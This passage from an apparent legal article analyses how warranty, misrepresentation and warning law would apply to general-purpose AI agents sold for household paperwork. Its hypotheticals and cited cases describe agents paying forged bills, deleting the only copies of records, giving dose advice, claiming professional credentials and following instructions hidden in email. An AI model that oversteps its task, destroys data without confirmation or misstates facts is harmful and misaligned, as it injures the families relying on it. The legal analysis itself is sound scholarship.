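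Judge Simons, the only dissenter in the New York Court of Appeals' *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.*, thought the jury had contradicted itself. He reasoned that strict liability covers both intended uses and other foreseeable uses, so a vehicle that is reasonably safe for all of them must also be safe for the intended ones. He also objected that jurors cannot know how safe a complicated product should be unless they consider the cost of a safer one. Without that comparison, a manufacturer might have to pay for injuries that no feasible design could have prevented.

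The first objection fails if benefits in one use can offset risks in another, since a vehicle can be worth having overall and still be a bad family car. The second is harder to answer, because a warranty claim can succeed even where no better design exists. But the seller can avoid liability by changing its advertising, just as Ford could have stopped recommending the Bronco II for commuting without redesigning it.

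Titone called the circumstances in *Denny* unusual, and Ausili found that the distinction between the two claims had rarely changed a case's outcome. In one case Ausili discusses, a federal court dismissed a warranty claim over a water heater that had scalded a child, partly because the heater had no second purpose. General-purpose models could make cases like *Denny* common, because a vendor that markets such a model for a narrow use is often selling a product whose main value lies outside that use.

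A vendor would take a risk by defending the household agent's design in court on the basis of its other uses, such as homework help and travel planning. It would then struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a parent asking about medicine. A jury will consider more uses foreseeable if the vendor takes credit for a broader range of benefits.

### Is a narrowly labeled agent like the pan?

The household agent and the pan were both general products that another company adapted slightly for one demanding job and advertised for that job. The vendor's instructions and the connection to the payment account are the parts of the agent that correspond to the pan's handles, which were its weak point. A model that drafts letters well can become dangerous when a vendor gives it access to money, much as a pan that was fine for cookies became dangerous with a heavy turkey in it.

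Some of the differences make the vendor's position worse. Castro could see and feel how small the handles were, but a family cannot see the instructions meant to keep the agent to its job, and awareness of the danger is one of the factors a New York jury weighs. T-Fal also had no easy way to enlarge the handles on pans already in people's kitchens. The vendor can change the agent's default settings for every household overnight, so a safer design costs less and the vendor has less excuse for not providing one.

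The pan also differs from an AI agent because it did nothing until someone lifted it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that tort law presupposes either a tool under someone's control or a person responsible for their own conduct, and that AI agents are neither. They also argue that an agent's independence can hide the human choices that led to the harm. This problem is serious when an agent invents its own way of doing a task, but less so when the claimant objects to a default setting, because the vendor chose that setting in advance. Independence also weakens the common defense that the claimant was at fault. The jury blamed Denny for most of her accident, but in Accident A nobody in the family did anything at the moment of payment.

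Perhaps the most important difference is that the Bronco II's designers faced a trade-off, because the features that helped it off-road also made it prone to roll over. Paying bills without asking does not help the household agent write better letters. The agent's usefulness for other tasks is therefore not a defense of that setting, though it may be a defense of risks that come with the model's general abilities. For example, the ability to follow instructions in ordinary language makes a model useful for nearly everything, but it also makes the model vulnerable to instructions that a stranger hides in an email.

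### The household agent in figures

The two tests can give different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose the household agent gives the average user $40 of benefit a year across all uses and causes $6 of expected harm, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A $5,000 loss that happens to one user in a thousand, for example, counts as $5. Paperwork accounts for $3 of the benefit and $5 of the expected harm. The other $37 of benefit comes from uses the vendor never advertised, which cause only $1 of the expected harm.

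In total, the benefits exceed the harm by $34. But a family that uses the agent only for paperwork would on average be $2 better off without it. That family has the same complaint as Denny, who paid for off-road abilities she did not want and bore the risk that came with them. The $2 loss is an illustration, not the legal standard, because New York's warranty rule does not involve weighing benefits against harm. A jury would have to decide whether an agent that costs one family in a thousand $5,000 is minimally safe for paying bills.

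Now suppose the vendor adopts the safer default, so that the agent asks before it makes a payment or deletes anything. The interruptions cost the average user $1 in convenience and prevent $4 of harm, all of it in paperwork tasks.

| Design and uses counted | Benefit | Expected harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation, all uses | $40 | $6 | $34 |
| No confirmation, paperwork only | $3 | $5 | −$2 |
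| Confirmation, all uses | $39 | $2 | $37 |
| Confirmation, paperwork only | $2 | $1 | $1 |

Once this alternative is available, the original design also fails the risk-utility test. The omitted step would have reduced each user's $40 benefit by $1, through inconvenience, and prevented $4 of harm, two-thirds of the total. Section 2(b) covers this kind of omission, even though the original design's benefit exceeds its harm by $34.

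The judge's instructions to the jury could still change the result. In *Castro*, the judge told jurors that a product is defective if a reasonable person who knew its dangers would conclude that the seller should not have marketed it in that condition. Jurors can apply that instruction by considering the product as a whole, and the household agent might pass because of its $34 surplus. In *Denny*, the judge told jurors to compare the vehicle's risks, usefulness and cost with those of an alternative design. The agent fails under that instruction because the version with confirmation is $3 better.

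The vendor's best response is to dispute the estimates. People who see a confirmation request several times a day may approve it without reading it, and the forged bill in Accident A looks like a real one. If the step prevented only 50 cents of harm, it would not justify $1 of inconvenience, and the family would need to propose a better design. For example, the agent could ask for confirmation only when a bill gives new bank details. These requests would be rare, and one would have flagged the forged bill.

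In tests by Qu and colleagues, coding agents that stopped to ask for confirmation overstepped far less often than more permissive ones. The agents were different products, so the confirmation step may not account for the whole gap, but the results would help a claimant show that a safer design is feasible. However, the tests involved software work, so they are weak evidence of how carefully a tired parent reads a payment request.

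A family with evidence that a safer default would have been easy to add may not need the dual-purpose argument. The argument matters more for errors that are hard to prevent. For example, the agent might occasionally misread a complicated tax form, and asking the parent to confirm would not help because the parent would miss the mistake too. If no better design is available, a risk-utility claim will probably fail, and the family would have to argue that an agent sold for household paperwork should be able to read a tax form.

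### Limits of the argument

The dual-purpose cases apply New York warranty law, and other states may not follow them. Titone relied on New York's legislature having kept implied warranty as a separate claim. He contrasted this with statutes in Oregon, Kansas, Connecticut and Washington that combine warranty and tort claims for injuries caused by products. *Castro* is a federal court's interpretation of New York law, and New York's courts do not have to accept it. In a state that uses only the risk-utility test, the vendor's advertising would be one consideration among several.

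Another difficulty is that the implied warranty applies to the sale of "goods", and the vendor can again argue that the agent is a service. A court could reasonably call the agent a product under tort law and still decide that sales law does not cover it.

If sales law applies, it may help the family in Accident A, which lost only money. *Denny* and *Castro* both involved bodily injuries, but contract law has traditionally compensated financial loss. In *Denny*, an industry group argued that the implied warranty should cover only such loss, and Titone rejected that limit. The family would probably have to bring this claim against the vendor and not the model developer because, as Simons pointed out in his dissent in the New York Court of Appeals, the state's legislature had removed the need for a direct contract only in cases of personal injury.

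It is also unclear what ordinary users expect of an AI agent. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited the consumer-expectations test to cases in which users can tell from everyday experience that a design falls below minimum safety. Soule had injured her ankles when a front wheel broke loose in a collision. The court thought that ordinary drivers know a car should not explode while idling at a stoplight, but have no idea how it should perform in a crash like Soule's.

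In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026), the California Court of Appeal applied this limit strictly. Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in her new Tesla Model X, and her two-year-old son climbed in and drove the car into her. The Model X had no start button. Owners could set it to require a PIN before driving, but Harcourt did not know this and testified that she would have used the feature. She relied only on the consumer-expectations test and lost, because the judges doubted that people share any assumption about how a car should guard against toddlers. The trial judge had said she might be right that the car was defective. Under the risk-utility test, she could have argued that Tesla should have included a start button or required every owner to set a PIN, but she had given up that claim before the trial.

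When users have little experience of a product, its advertising may provide some evidence of what they expect from it. Ausili advises lawyers to ask for sales training materials, focus group studies and drafts of advertisements, since these can show what a company led buyers to expect. In *Castro*, an internal sheet for QVC's sales staff listed both turkey and lasagna as uses for the pan. Customers never saw the sheet, so it could not have shaped their expectations, but Calabresi used it to interpret the television commercial. A vendor's instructions to its agent could be used in the same way, because they record the job the vendor intended it to do.

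The household agent's customers would also have a stronger claim if they named the missing safeguard. Jurors may not know how reliably an AI agent should detect a forged bill, but most computer users have been asked to confirm before permanently deleting a file, and many have had to confirm a payment in a banking app. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a bus passenger complained that there was no grab bar within reach of her seat, and the Supreme Court of California let jurors draw on their own experience of buses. A complaint that the agent deleted the only copies of the family's records without asking for confirmation is similar. A broader complaint that an agent should never delete important records is closer to Harcourt's, and a family that makes it should also bring a risk-utility claim.

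## When is the marketing itself the legal wrong?

In *Denny* and *Castro*, advertising helped establish which uses a product had to be safe for. Other legal claims treat the seller's statement as the wrong in itself. A family bringing one of these claims does not have to propose a safer design, and some of the claims apply whether the household agent is a product or a service. But the family has to identify a statement and show that it was false or misleading and, in most cases, that someone relied on it. These claims suit cases where the agent does its advertised job worse than the vendor said it would, but they fit poorly when the harm comes from an ability the vendor never mentioned.

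### The claims and what separates them

Fraud is usually the hardest to prove. The claimant must show that the defendant made a false statement of material fact, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable person's decision. The defendant must have known the statement was false or not cared whether it was true, and must have intended the claimant to rely on it. The claimant must also have justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss. If the vendor's engineers had reported that the agent often pays forged bills, and the vendor still advertised that it "spots every fake", the family in Accident A would have a good fraud claim, provided it could obtain the engineers' report.

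A speaker who believed a statement can still be liable for negligent misrepresentation if they did not take reasonable care to check it. Some states, including New York, also require a special relationship between the parties, which an ordinary purchase may not create.

Section 402B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts does not require fault. A seller who misrepresents a material fact about the "character or quality" of goods to the public is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on the statement, even if the seller was honest and careful, and even if the consumer bought the goods from someone else. Section 9 of the Restatement (Third) combines fraudulent, negligent and innocent misrepresentations in a single rule covering harm to persons or property. Neither section requires a defect, but the family in Accident A cannot recover under either section because it lost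 only money.

The two warranty claims come from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose sales rules almost every state has adopted. Under section 2-313, a seller creates an express warranty by any statement of fact, promise or description of the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". Section 2-315 adds an implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. It applies when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for, and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose them. The drafters' comment gives the example of a seller who knows that a customer wants shoes for climbing mountains rather than for ordinary walking.

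Paying bills is an ordinary purpose of the household agent, because the vendor sells it for that. A fitness claim requires a purpose particular to the buyer, which the vendor has reason to know. Suppose a woman writes in the vendor's sales chat that she has to settle her late father's estate, and the reply recommends the premium plan. The vendor has reason to know her purpose, and she can prove that with the chat log. The parents in Accident C have no such claim, because they never told the vendor that they would ask about medicine.

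Deceptive-practices statutes are the broadest. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can enforce it. States have similar statutes, many of which let consumers sue. In California, a plaintiff has to show that a significant portion of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled.

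| Claim | Fault required | Reliance | Loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Knowledge or recklessness | Justifiable reliance | Financial or physical |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Carelessness | Justifiable reliance | Financial or physical, with limits in some states |
| Section 402B | None | Justifiable reliance | Physical harm |
| Express warranty | None | Statement must be part of the bargain | Financial or physical |
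| Fitness for a particular purpose | None | Reliance on the seller's choice of goods | Financial or physical |
| Deceptive practices | Usually none | Not needed by the FTC; varies in private suits | Mostly financial |

### "Completely safe"

Most disputes over advertising depend on whether the seller stated a fact or merely praised its goods. Lawyers call such praise puffery, and it creates no liability for misrepresentation because a reasonable buyer does not take it literally.

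The classic illustration is a backyard golf trainer called the Golfing Gizmo, a ball on a long cord that springs back after each shot. Louise Hauter gave one to her 13-year-old son Fred for Christmas in 1966. The carton was labeled "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player." The following July, Fred apparently hit under the ball and caught the cord with his club. The ball looped back and struck his temple, causing brain damage. A jury found for the manufacturer and the seller, but the trial judge overrode its verdict. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the Supreme Court of California upheld the judge's decision.

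The court treated the words on the carton as a statement of fact because they described an important characteristic of the product. It compared them to claims in earlier cases that a vaporizer was "practically foolproof" and a windshield was "shatterproof." It distinguished them from sales talk that was not a statement of fact, such as the description of a jukebox as "a good machine" and the Gizmo catalog's suggestion that a beginner would be challenging Jack Nicklaus after a few hours' practice.

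The defendants also argued that the Gizmo was safe if the player hit the ball squarely. But they had sold it to beginners, and their own instructions explained what would happen when a player hooked, sliced or topped the ball. The court held that the promise had to cover the mistakes such customers would make, whatever the defendants had privately meant. A vendor that advertises "safe bill payment" would have the same difficulty arguing later that it meant only genuine bills, because it connected the agent to the family's email, where forged bills are to be expected.

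Fred won on misrepresentation, express and implied warranty, and defective design. Justice Clark agreed with the result but would have decided the case on express warranty alone. That claim was the simplest because, as the majority noted, the Uniform Commercial Code does not make the buyer prove reliance on a particular promise. Commentators disagreed about whether a seller could avoid liability by proving that the buyer had not relied on it. The court did not decide this question because Fred had read and believed the words on the carton.

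The court described a trend toward treating less sales talk as puffery, but courts still excuse a good deal of it. *Mix-and-match ad campaign actionable but "instant whitening" claims were mere puffery* (Tushnet, 2026) discusses a suit against the tooth-whitening company Hismile. The judge dismissed the challenge to "instant whitening" because "instant" was a general, subjective claim and not a quantifiable one. But Hismile posted at least 15 videos a day on TikTok, and the judge refused to make customers search through more than a thousand of them for the one they had seen. That reasoning might help someone who bought an AI agent after weeks of similar advertisements.

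### What does "built for household paperwork" promise?

"Built for household paperwork" falls somewhere between puffery, such as "your brilliant new assistant," and a statement of fact, such as "never pays the same bill twice." It describes the goods, so it can create an express warranty that the agent is at least suited to paperwork. But it gives no error rate, so a court would probably not read it as a promise that the agent can detect a good forgery.

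The phrase may also imply something about how the vendor made the agent. If the vendor only wrote instructions for a general-purpose model and never tested it on actual bills, a buyer could fairly complain that nobody really built it for paperwork. The FTC has long held that an objective claim in an advertisement implies that the advertiser had a reasonable basis for it. Under that approach, a lack of testing can make an advertisement deceptive even if nobody proves that the agent performs badly.

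A family suing on its own may not be able to use this argument. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003), a California appeals court held that private plaintiffs have to prove an advertising claim false and cannot make the seller substantiate it. The family would need evidence of how the agent performs, such as test results or a record of similar mistakes in other households.

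### The robot lawyer and later FTC cases

The FTC's best-known case of this kind concerned DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company advertised "ironclad" demand letters and said it could check a small business's website for violations of the law. It also displayed a flattering quotation it attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, but the words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosted for young people.

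The FTC's strongest allegation was that DoNotPay had not tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. When it made the settlement final, the FTC (2025) also said that the company had not hired any lawyers to check the quality of the service's legal work. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify its subscribers, but it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The settlement indicates what the agency thinks the law requires, but it is not a court ruling.

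The FTC's final order in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.* bars the company from claiming that a service performs like a professional unless the company has competent and reliable evidence. This evidence must come from tests or studies that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The professional services covered include bookkeeping. The order binds only DoNotPay, but a vendor that advertises its household agent as "your AI bookkeeper" would be wise to compare the agent with human bookkeepers before making that claim.

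None of the commissioners objected to cheap substitutes for lawyers. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, wrote that he doubted the public would benefit from enforcing lawyers' monopoly against a company that honestly advertised a system less capable than a lawyer. On this view, a vendor can sell a mediocre agent as long as it does not overstate how good the agent is.

The FTC brought a case against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content had found only 53 percent accuracy. According to the Federal Register (2025) notice, the alleged cause was that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy. Workado had sold a narrow tool as a general one. A vendor that markets an untested general model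 for paperwork does the reverse, but testing the product on the material customers actually use would expose the problem in both cases.

Other cases have less to do with what an AI product can do. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, whose marketing included claims about agentic AI and replacing human employees (DLA Piper, 2025). But much of the case concerned allegedly false claims about earnings, business growth and refunds (National Law Review, 2026). The March 2026 settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the operators will pay $50,000 because they could not afford the full amount, CFO Dive reports. In August 2026 the FTC finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for allegedly deceiving customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026).

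Holland & Knight (2026) describe the FTC's current policy as a "dual approach". The agency still pursues false statements about what AI products can do, but it has cut back on cases about the capabilities themselves. The change particularly affects general-purpose tools. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson dissented and, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* (October 2026), warned against penalizing a developer because other people could misuse a multipurpose tool. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. A vendor therefore has more reason to worry about the FTC if it exaggerates its agent's skill at paperwork than if it leaves unadvertised abilities switched on. The policy does not excuse companies for what their agents do, and Zweifel-Keegan argues that consumer protection liability extends to agents'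 autonomous actions.

### An error rate in a sales pitch

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their states' statutes. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). The attorney general's office said the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about how safe the software was.

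Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises, or to have an independent auditor support the claim. The definition matters because an error rate depends on which errors count as severe, who looks for them and how thoroughly. If the household agent's vendor advertised that the agent "pays 99.9 percent of bills correctly", the figure might come from a test set with no forged bills. It would then be accurate for the test but would mislead a family worried about fraud.

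### When the agent makes the false statement

People wrote the advertisements in these cases, but an AI agent can also make false statements on its own, including about the company that runs it. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page saying the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied on time, but Air Canada refused.

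In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Christopher Rivers applied the ordinary elements of negligent misrepresentation. He found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, its chatbot's statement was misleading, the airline had not taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

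The decision does not bind other courts, including American ones, and Air Canada offered little evidence in its defense. It did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on. Still, the reasoning would easily apply to a household agent that misstates its vendor's refund policy.

Accident C is harder. The agent's false statement about a dose concerned medicine, not the "character or quality" of the agent, so section 402B does not cover it. An answer to one parent is also hardly a statement "to the public". Negligent misrepresentation is the better claim, and the main dispute would be whether the parents' reliance was reasonable. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's fares, whereas the parents asked a paperwork agent about a child's fever, and the vendor could say that its label should have made them cautious. The narrow label helps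 the vendor more against this claim than it would against a design claim.

The vendor's position is weaker if the agent claims to be qualified. In *Garcia*, the complaint alleged that a Character.AI character presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist. Judge Conway let the claim under Florida's deceptive-practices statute go forward, but the case settled before the plaintiff had to prove the allegation. If the household agent told the parents that it had a nurse's training, their reliance would be easier to defend, and the vendor would have difficulty explaining why it let the agent say so.

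### Tesla's Autopilot

The complaint about Tesla's Autopilot is that its name suggested the driver-assistance software could do much more than it could, the opposite of the complaint about the household agent. Drivers using Autopilot had to keep watching the road and be ready to take over.

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle and two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the fault. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026.

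The plaintiffs heavily emphasized Tesla's promotion of Autopilot, but the jury decided claims for defective design and failure to warn, not misrepresentation. Bloom had dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim before trial. The victims were bystanders who had not bought the car or relied on anything Tesla said about it. Marketing can thus be powerful evidence even when it is not itself the legal wrong, because it helps explain why a driver would trust the system too much.

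California's Department of Motor Vehicles treated the names of Tesla's driving features as a violation. It accused Tesla of deceptive advertising in 2022, and in December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The proposed penalty was a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had done so and would avoid the suspension. The department could act without waiting for an accident because nobody had to prove that a particular driver had relied on the names, but its case did not change how the cars drove.

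### Half-truths and silence

An accurate statement can mislead because of what it leaves out. In *Junius Construction v. Cohen* (1931), a seller of land in New York told the buyer about two planned streets near the edges of the plot but not about a third that would cut through it. The court treated the incomplete list as a misrepresentation, since a buyer who hears of two streets will assume there are no others that matter.

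The household agent's vendor could easily do something similar. Suppose it advertises that the agent "asks before paying a new company". The forged bill in Accident A carries the name of the family's existing electricity company, so the agent pays it without asking. The advertisement is literally true, but it would lead most families to believe that money cannot go to a stranger's account without their approval.

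Sellers are harder to hold liable for saying nothing than for saying something misleading. In *Brown v. The Brita Products Co* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out California's rule. A seller can be liable for an omission that contradicts something it said, or for omitting a fact it had a duty to disclose. Without a contrary statement, that duty arises only when a product has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk or defeats its central function. The omitted fact must also be material.

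Nicholas Brown paid about $15 for a Brita water pitcher and filter. He complained that Brita had not disclosed that the filter would leave detectable amounts of arsenic, uranium and other contaminants in his water. The packaging named the five substances the filter reduced and referred to a data sheet for details. The court rejected Brown's claim because no reasonable consumer would expect a cheap filter to remove everything. It did not decide whether there was a safety defect.

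Under this rule, the household agent's vendor generally does not have to list everything else the agent can do. An extra ability is not a defect just because the buyer did not know about it, and many buyers would welcome it. The parents in Accident C would have to argue that giving unreliable medical advice is a safety defect, which is close to the design claim they could bring anyway. They would also have to show that the missing fact was material. The vendor would reply that people choosing paperwork software do not ask how it handles questions about fevers. A parent might answer that anyone with small children would want to know, but that fact is less obviously material than one about paying bills.

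Their case is much stronger if the vendor advertised the limit itself. "Only does paperwork" and "always stays on task" are factual claims, and they are false if the agent recommends a dose of medicine. Such claims are risky for a vendor that relies only on written instructions to keep the agent on task, because such instructions failed with some of the models in *OffTopicEval*.

Even a successful consumer claim may get the parents in Accident C only a refund of the subscription, not compensation for their child's injury. Two of the three California statutes in *Brita*, the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law, allow private plaintiffs to obtain refunds and court orders but not damages.

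### Why a broken promise can survive when a design claim fails

YOLO was an app for sending anonymous messages through Snapchat, popular with teenagers. It told new users that it would reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages and ban people for inappropriate use. It had at most ten employees and about ten million active users. One teenager, Carson Bride, received a stream of humiliating messages, tried and failed to find out who was sending them, and died by suicide in June 2020. Another teenager asked YOLO to identify her harassers and received no answer.

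In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Tech., Inc.* (2024), Bride's family and three other teenagers sued over both the design of YOLO's anonymous messaging app and the company's promises. The Ninth Circuit asked where the legal duty behind each claim came from. The claims for defective design and failure to warn blamed YOLO for the danger of anonymous messages. Section 230 barred those claims because the harm in the messages came from other users' words. The court let the misrepresentation claims continue because the duty behind them came from YOLO's own promise, even though YOLO might have needed to moderate messages to keep it.

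The same separation can help against other defenses. Even if a higher court decides that a chatbot's output is protected speech, the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. If a court decides that the household agent is a service, section 402B and the sales warranties may not apply, but fraud law and the deceptive-practices statutes still apply.

A claim that gets past a defense can still fail, as the later history of *Bride* shows. YOLO stopped defending itself, which normally makes a default judgment easy to win, but Judge Fred Slaughter refused to grant one in March 2026 and again in May. Bloomberg Law's *Anonymous Messaging App Escapes Deceptive Ad Suit Over Bullying* (2026) reports that he also refused to let the plaintiffs try a third time.

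Slaughter found terms such as "harassing messages" and "inappropriate usage" too subjective to enforce. He read the statements as threats to bullies rather than promises to their victims, and was not persuaded that relying on them was justified. Goldman (2026), in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up*, says that the statements were never promises and that the Ninth Circuit gave the families false hope by reviving the case. That seems too harsh on the appeals court, which had decided only that Section 230 did not block the claims and had expressly left YOLO's other defenses open. But Goldman is right that the exception for promises is of little use to a plaintiff who cannot point to a clear promise.

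In his May ruling, Slaughter contrasted YOLO's statements with a claim such as "this moisturizer is oil-free", which is true or false for every customer. "Asks before every payment" is a promise of that kind, and the family in Accident A could show from the agent's records that the vendor broke it. "Flags suspicious bills" is closer to YOLO's promise to ban people for inappropriate use, because the parties would first have to agree on what counts as suspicious, and the forged bill looked ordinary.

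## What must the vendor warn about, and when is a warning not enough?

Under the rule in *Brita*, a company that has said nothing misleading rarely has to disclose facts about its product. Product liability law imposes a wider duty to disclose when people could be hurt. This duty is awkward for a vendor that labels its agent for a narrow use, because many of the agent's dangers come from uses the vendor never planned and would rather not mention.

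### What the duty covers

Under section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and their absence leaves it "not reasonably safe". California requires a warning only if the seller knew of the danger or could have discovered it from the best scientific knowledge available when it supplied the product. No seller has to warn about a danger that ordinary users would recognize, such as the sharpness of a knife.

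In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the Supreme Court of California explained that a manufacturer can be strictly liable for not warning of a known risk even if it reasonably decided the risk was too small to mention. That decision can be a defense to a negligence claim.

The duty to warn about knowable risks is demanding for AI vendors, because researchers publish so much about how agents fail. A vendor that never tested its household agent on a request to tidy folders could still have read Qu and colleagues' finding that coding agents deleted the only backup of some passwords. But a vendor does not have to warn about a failure that no available test would have revealed.

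### What a narrow label leaves out

In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), a mother in Virginia was polishing furniture and left the room for a few minutes. Her 14-month-old son drank some of the polish and died. The federal appeals court looked to foreseeable use, as Tobriner later did in *Barker*. The company did not intend anyone to drink the polish, but it could foresee that people would use it in homes with small children.

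The label warned in large letters at the top that the polish could catch fire, and in smaller letters at the bottom, after the directions, that it might be harmful if swallowed. The mother had read and followed the fire warning but had not read further. The court allowed the jury to find the second warning inadequate.

The household agent's vendor could make the same mistake. Suppose its setup screen warns customers to watch for forged bills and to check tax forms before signing. Both warnings are useful, but a family that reads them may assume they cover all the agent's dangers. The family thinks of the agent as paperwork software, so they have little reason to wonder what else it will attempt, or whether anyone checked that it does those things safely.

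The vendor can reply, as it would to a misrepresentation claim, that its label should have made the family cautious. That argument would probably succeed if the agent answered medical questions clumsily. But a general-purpose model writes about fevers as fluently as it writes about invoices, so the parent can't tell from its tone that they are using it for something the vendor didn't test.

A full list of the agent's untested abilities would be endless, and a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. observed in *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988) that each item added to a warning makes the rest harder to take in. A short general statement would serve better here and would give the family the fact that the label obscures. For example, the vendor could write, "We have tested this agent only on bills, filing and letters. It will try to do other things, and it may do them badly."

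### Who has to receive the warning, and would it have helped?

Sometimes a seller can warn someone other than the person at risk. Under the learned-intermediary rule, the manufacturer of a prescription drug generally has to warn the doctor, who knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe. The rule hardly applies to the household agent because no professional stands between the vendor and the family. It might matter for an agent that a hospital uses under a doctor's supervision.

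The sophisticated-user rule removes the duty to warn people who should already know of the danger from their training. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the Supreme Court of California applied it to a certified air-conditioning technician who had inhaled a gas that forms when refrigerant is heated. An accounting firm that buys a bookkeeping agent might be expected to know about payment fraud. A family would not be expected to know this, and even the accountants would have learned little in their training about how a language model fails.

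The claimant also has to show that the missing warning made a difference, which is difficult because it means proving what someone would have done if warned. Many states make this easier with a heeding presumption, under which the court assumes that the person would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the defendant shows otherwise. In California, the claimant generally has to prove it. An AI vendor may have unusually good evidence on this question, since its records could show that a customer dismissed earlier notices within a second of seeing them.

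### Dangers that a warning does not excuse

A 1965 Restatement comment suggested that a product was not defective if it carried a warning and was safe for anyone who followed it. That would let a company choose the cheapest response to any danger, usually a warning label. The Restatement (Third) rejected the idea. A seller must remove a risk by changing the design when it reasonably can, and warnings are for the risks that remain.

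The Supreme Court of Texas followed the newer rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic mounted a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim and leaned over it while he pumped it up, and the tire exploded and injured him. A label on the tire warned against this mistake and included a drawing of a worker being thrown into the air. The court still upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, because there was evidence that a stronger edge on the tire would have prevented the explosion and that competitors already used one. Four of the nine justices dissented.

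Accident B, in which the household agent deletes the only copies of the family's records, is similar. If the setup screen had warned that the agent may delete files permanently, a few careful parents would have made backups. But the vendor could also have kept deleted files in a folder for 30 days, which would have saved the records of every family, including those that never read the screen. If such a folder is easy to add, the warning is a weak defense.

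In software, a warning can also be a design feature. A message displayed just before a deletion, with a list of the files and a notice that no other copy exists, is both a warning and a safer default. Much of its advantage over a warning at setup comes from timing, since a sentence that a parent read in March is of little use in November, when the agent is about to empty a folder.

### "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment"

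Companies whose products answer health questions often rely on a disclaimer. Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes for the defense side, discusses a health feature that a major AI company introduced in 2026. Users can upload their medical records and ask about symptoms, medications and lab results. The company describes the feature as informational and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

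This wording closely follows American medical-device law, which covers software intended for use in diagnosing or treating disease. It may therefore be meant for regulators as much as for patients. It is a poor warning because it describes only the company's intention. Users don't learn from it that the answers may be wrong or which questions are risky.

Lanphear expects claimants to argue that such a disclaimer is inadequate when the product's design invites the use it disclaims. She also points out that the disclaimer is weaker if the AI's replies contradict it, for instance when a user asks directly whether this is medical advice. One way to judge a disclaimer is to ask how useful the product would be to a customer who obeyed it. A symptom checker, for example, would be of little use to someone who never relied on it to assess a symptom.

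Two suits from 2026 may test these arguments. In July, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes the case as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. Winters alleges that he consulted ChatGPT for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to Quartz (2026), he says it told him to rest in a recliner and that only eight to ten more episodes would justify seeing a professional. He later nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs.

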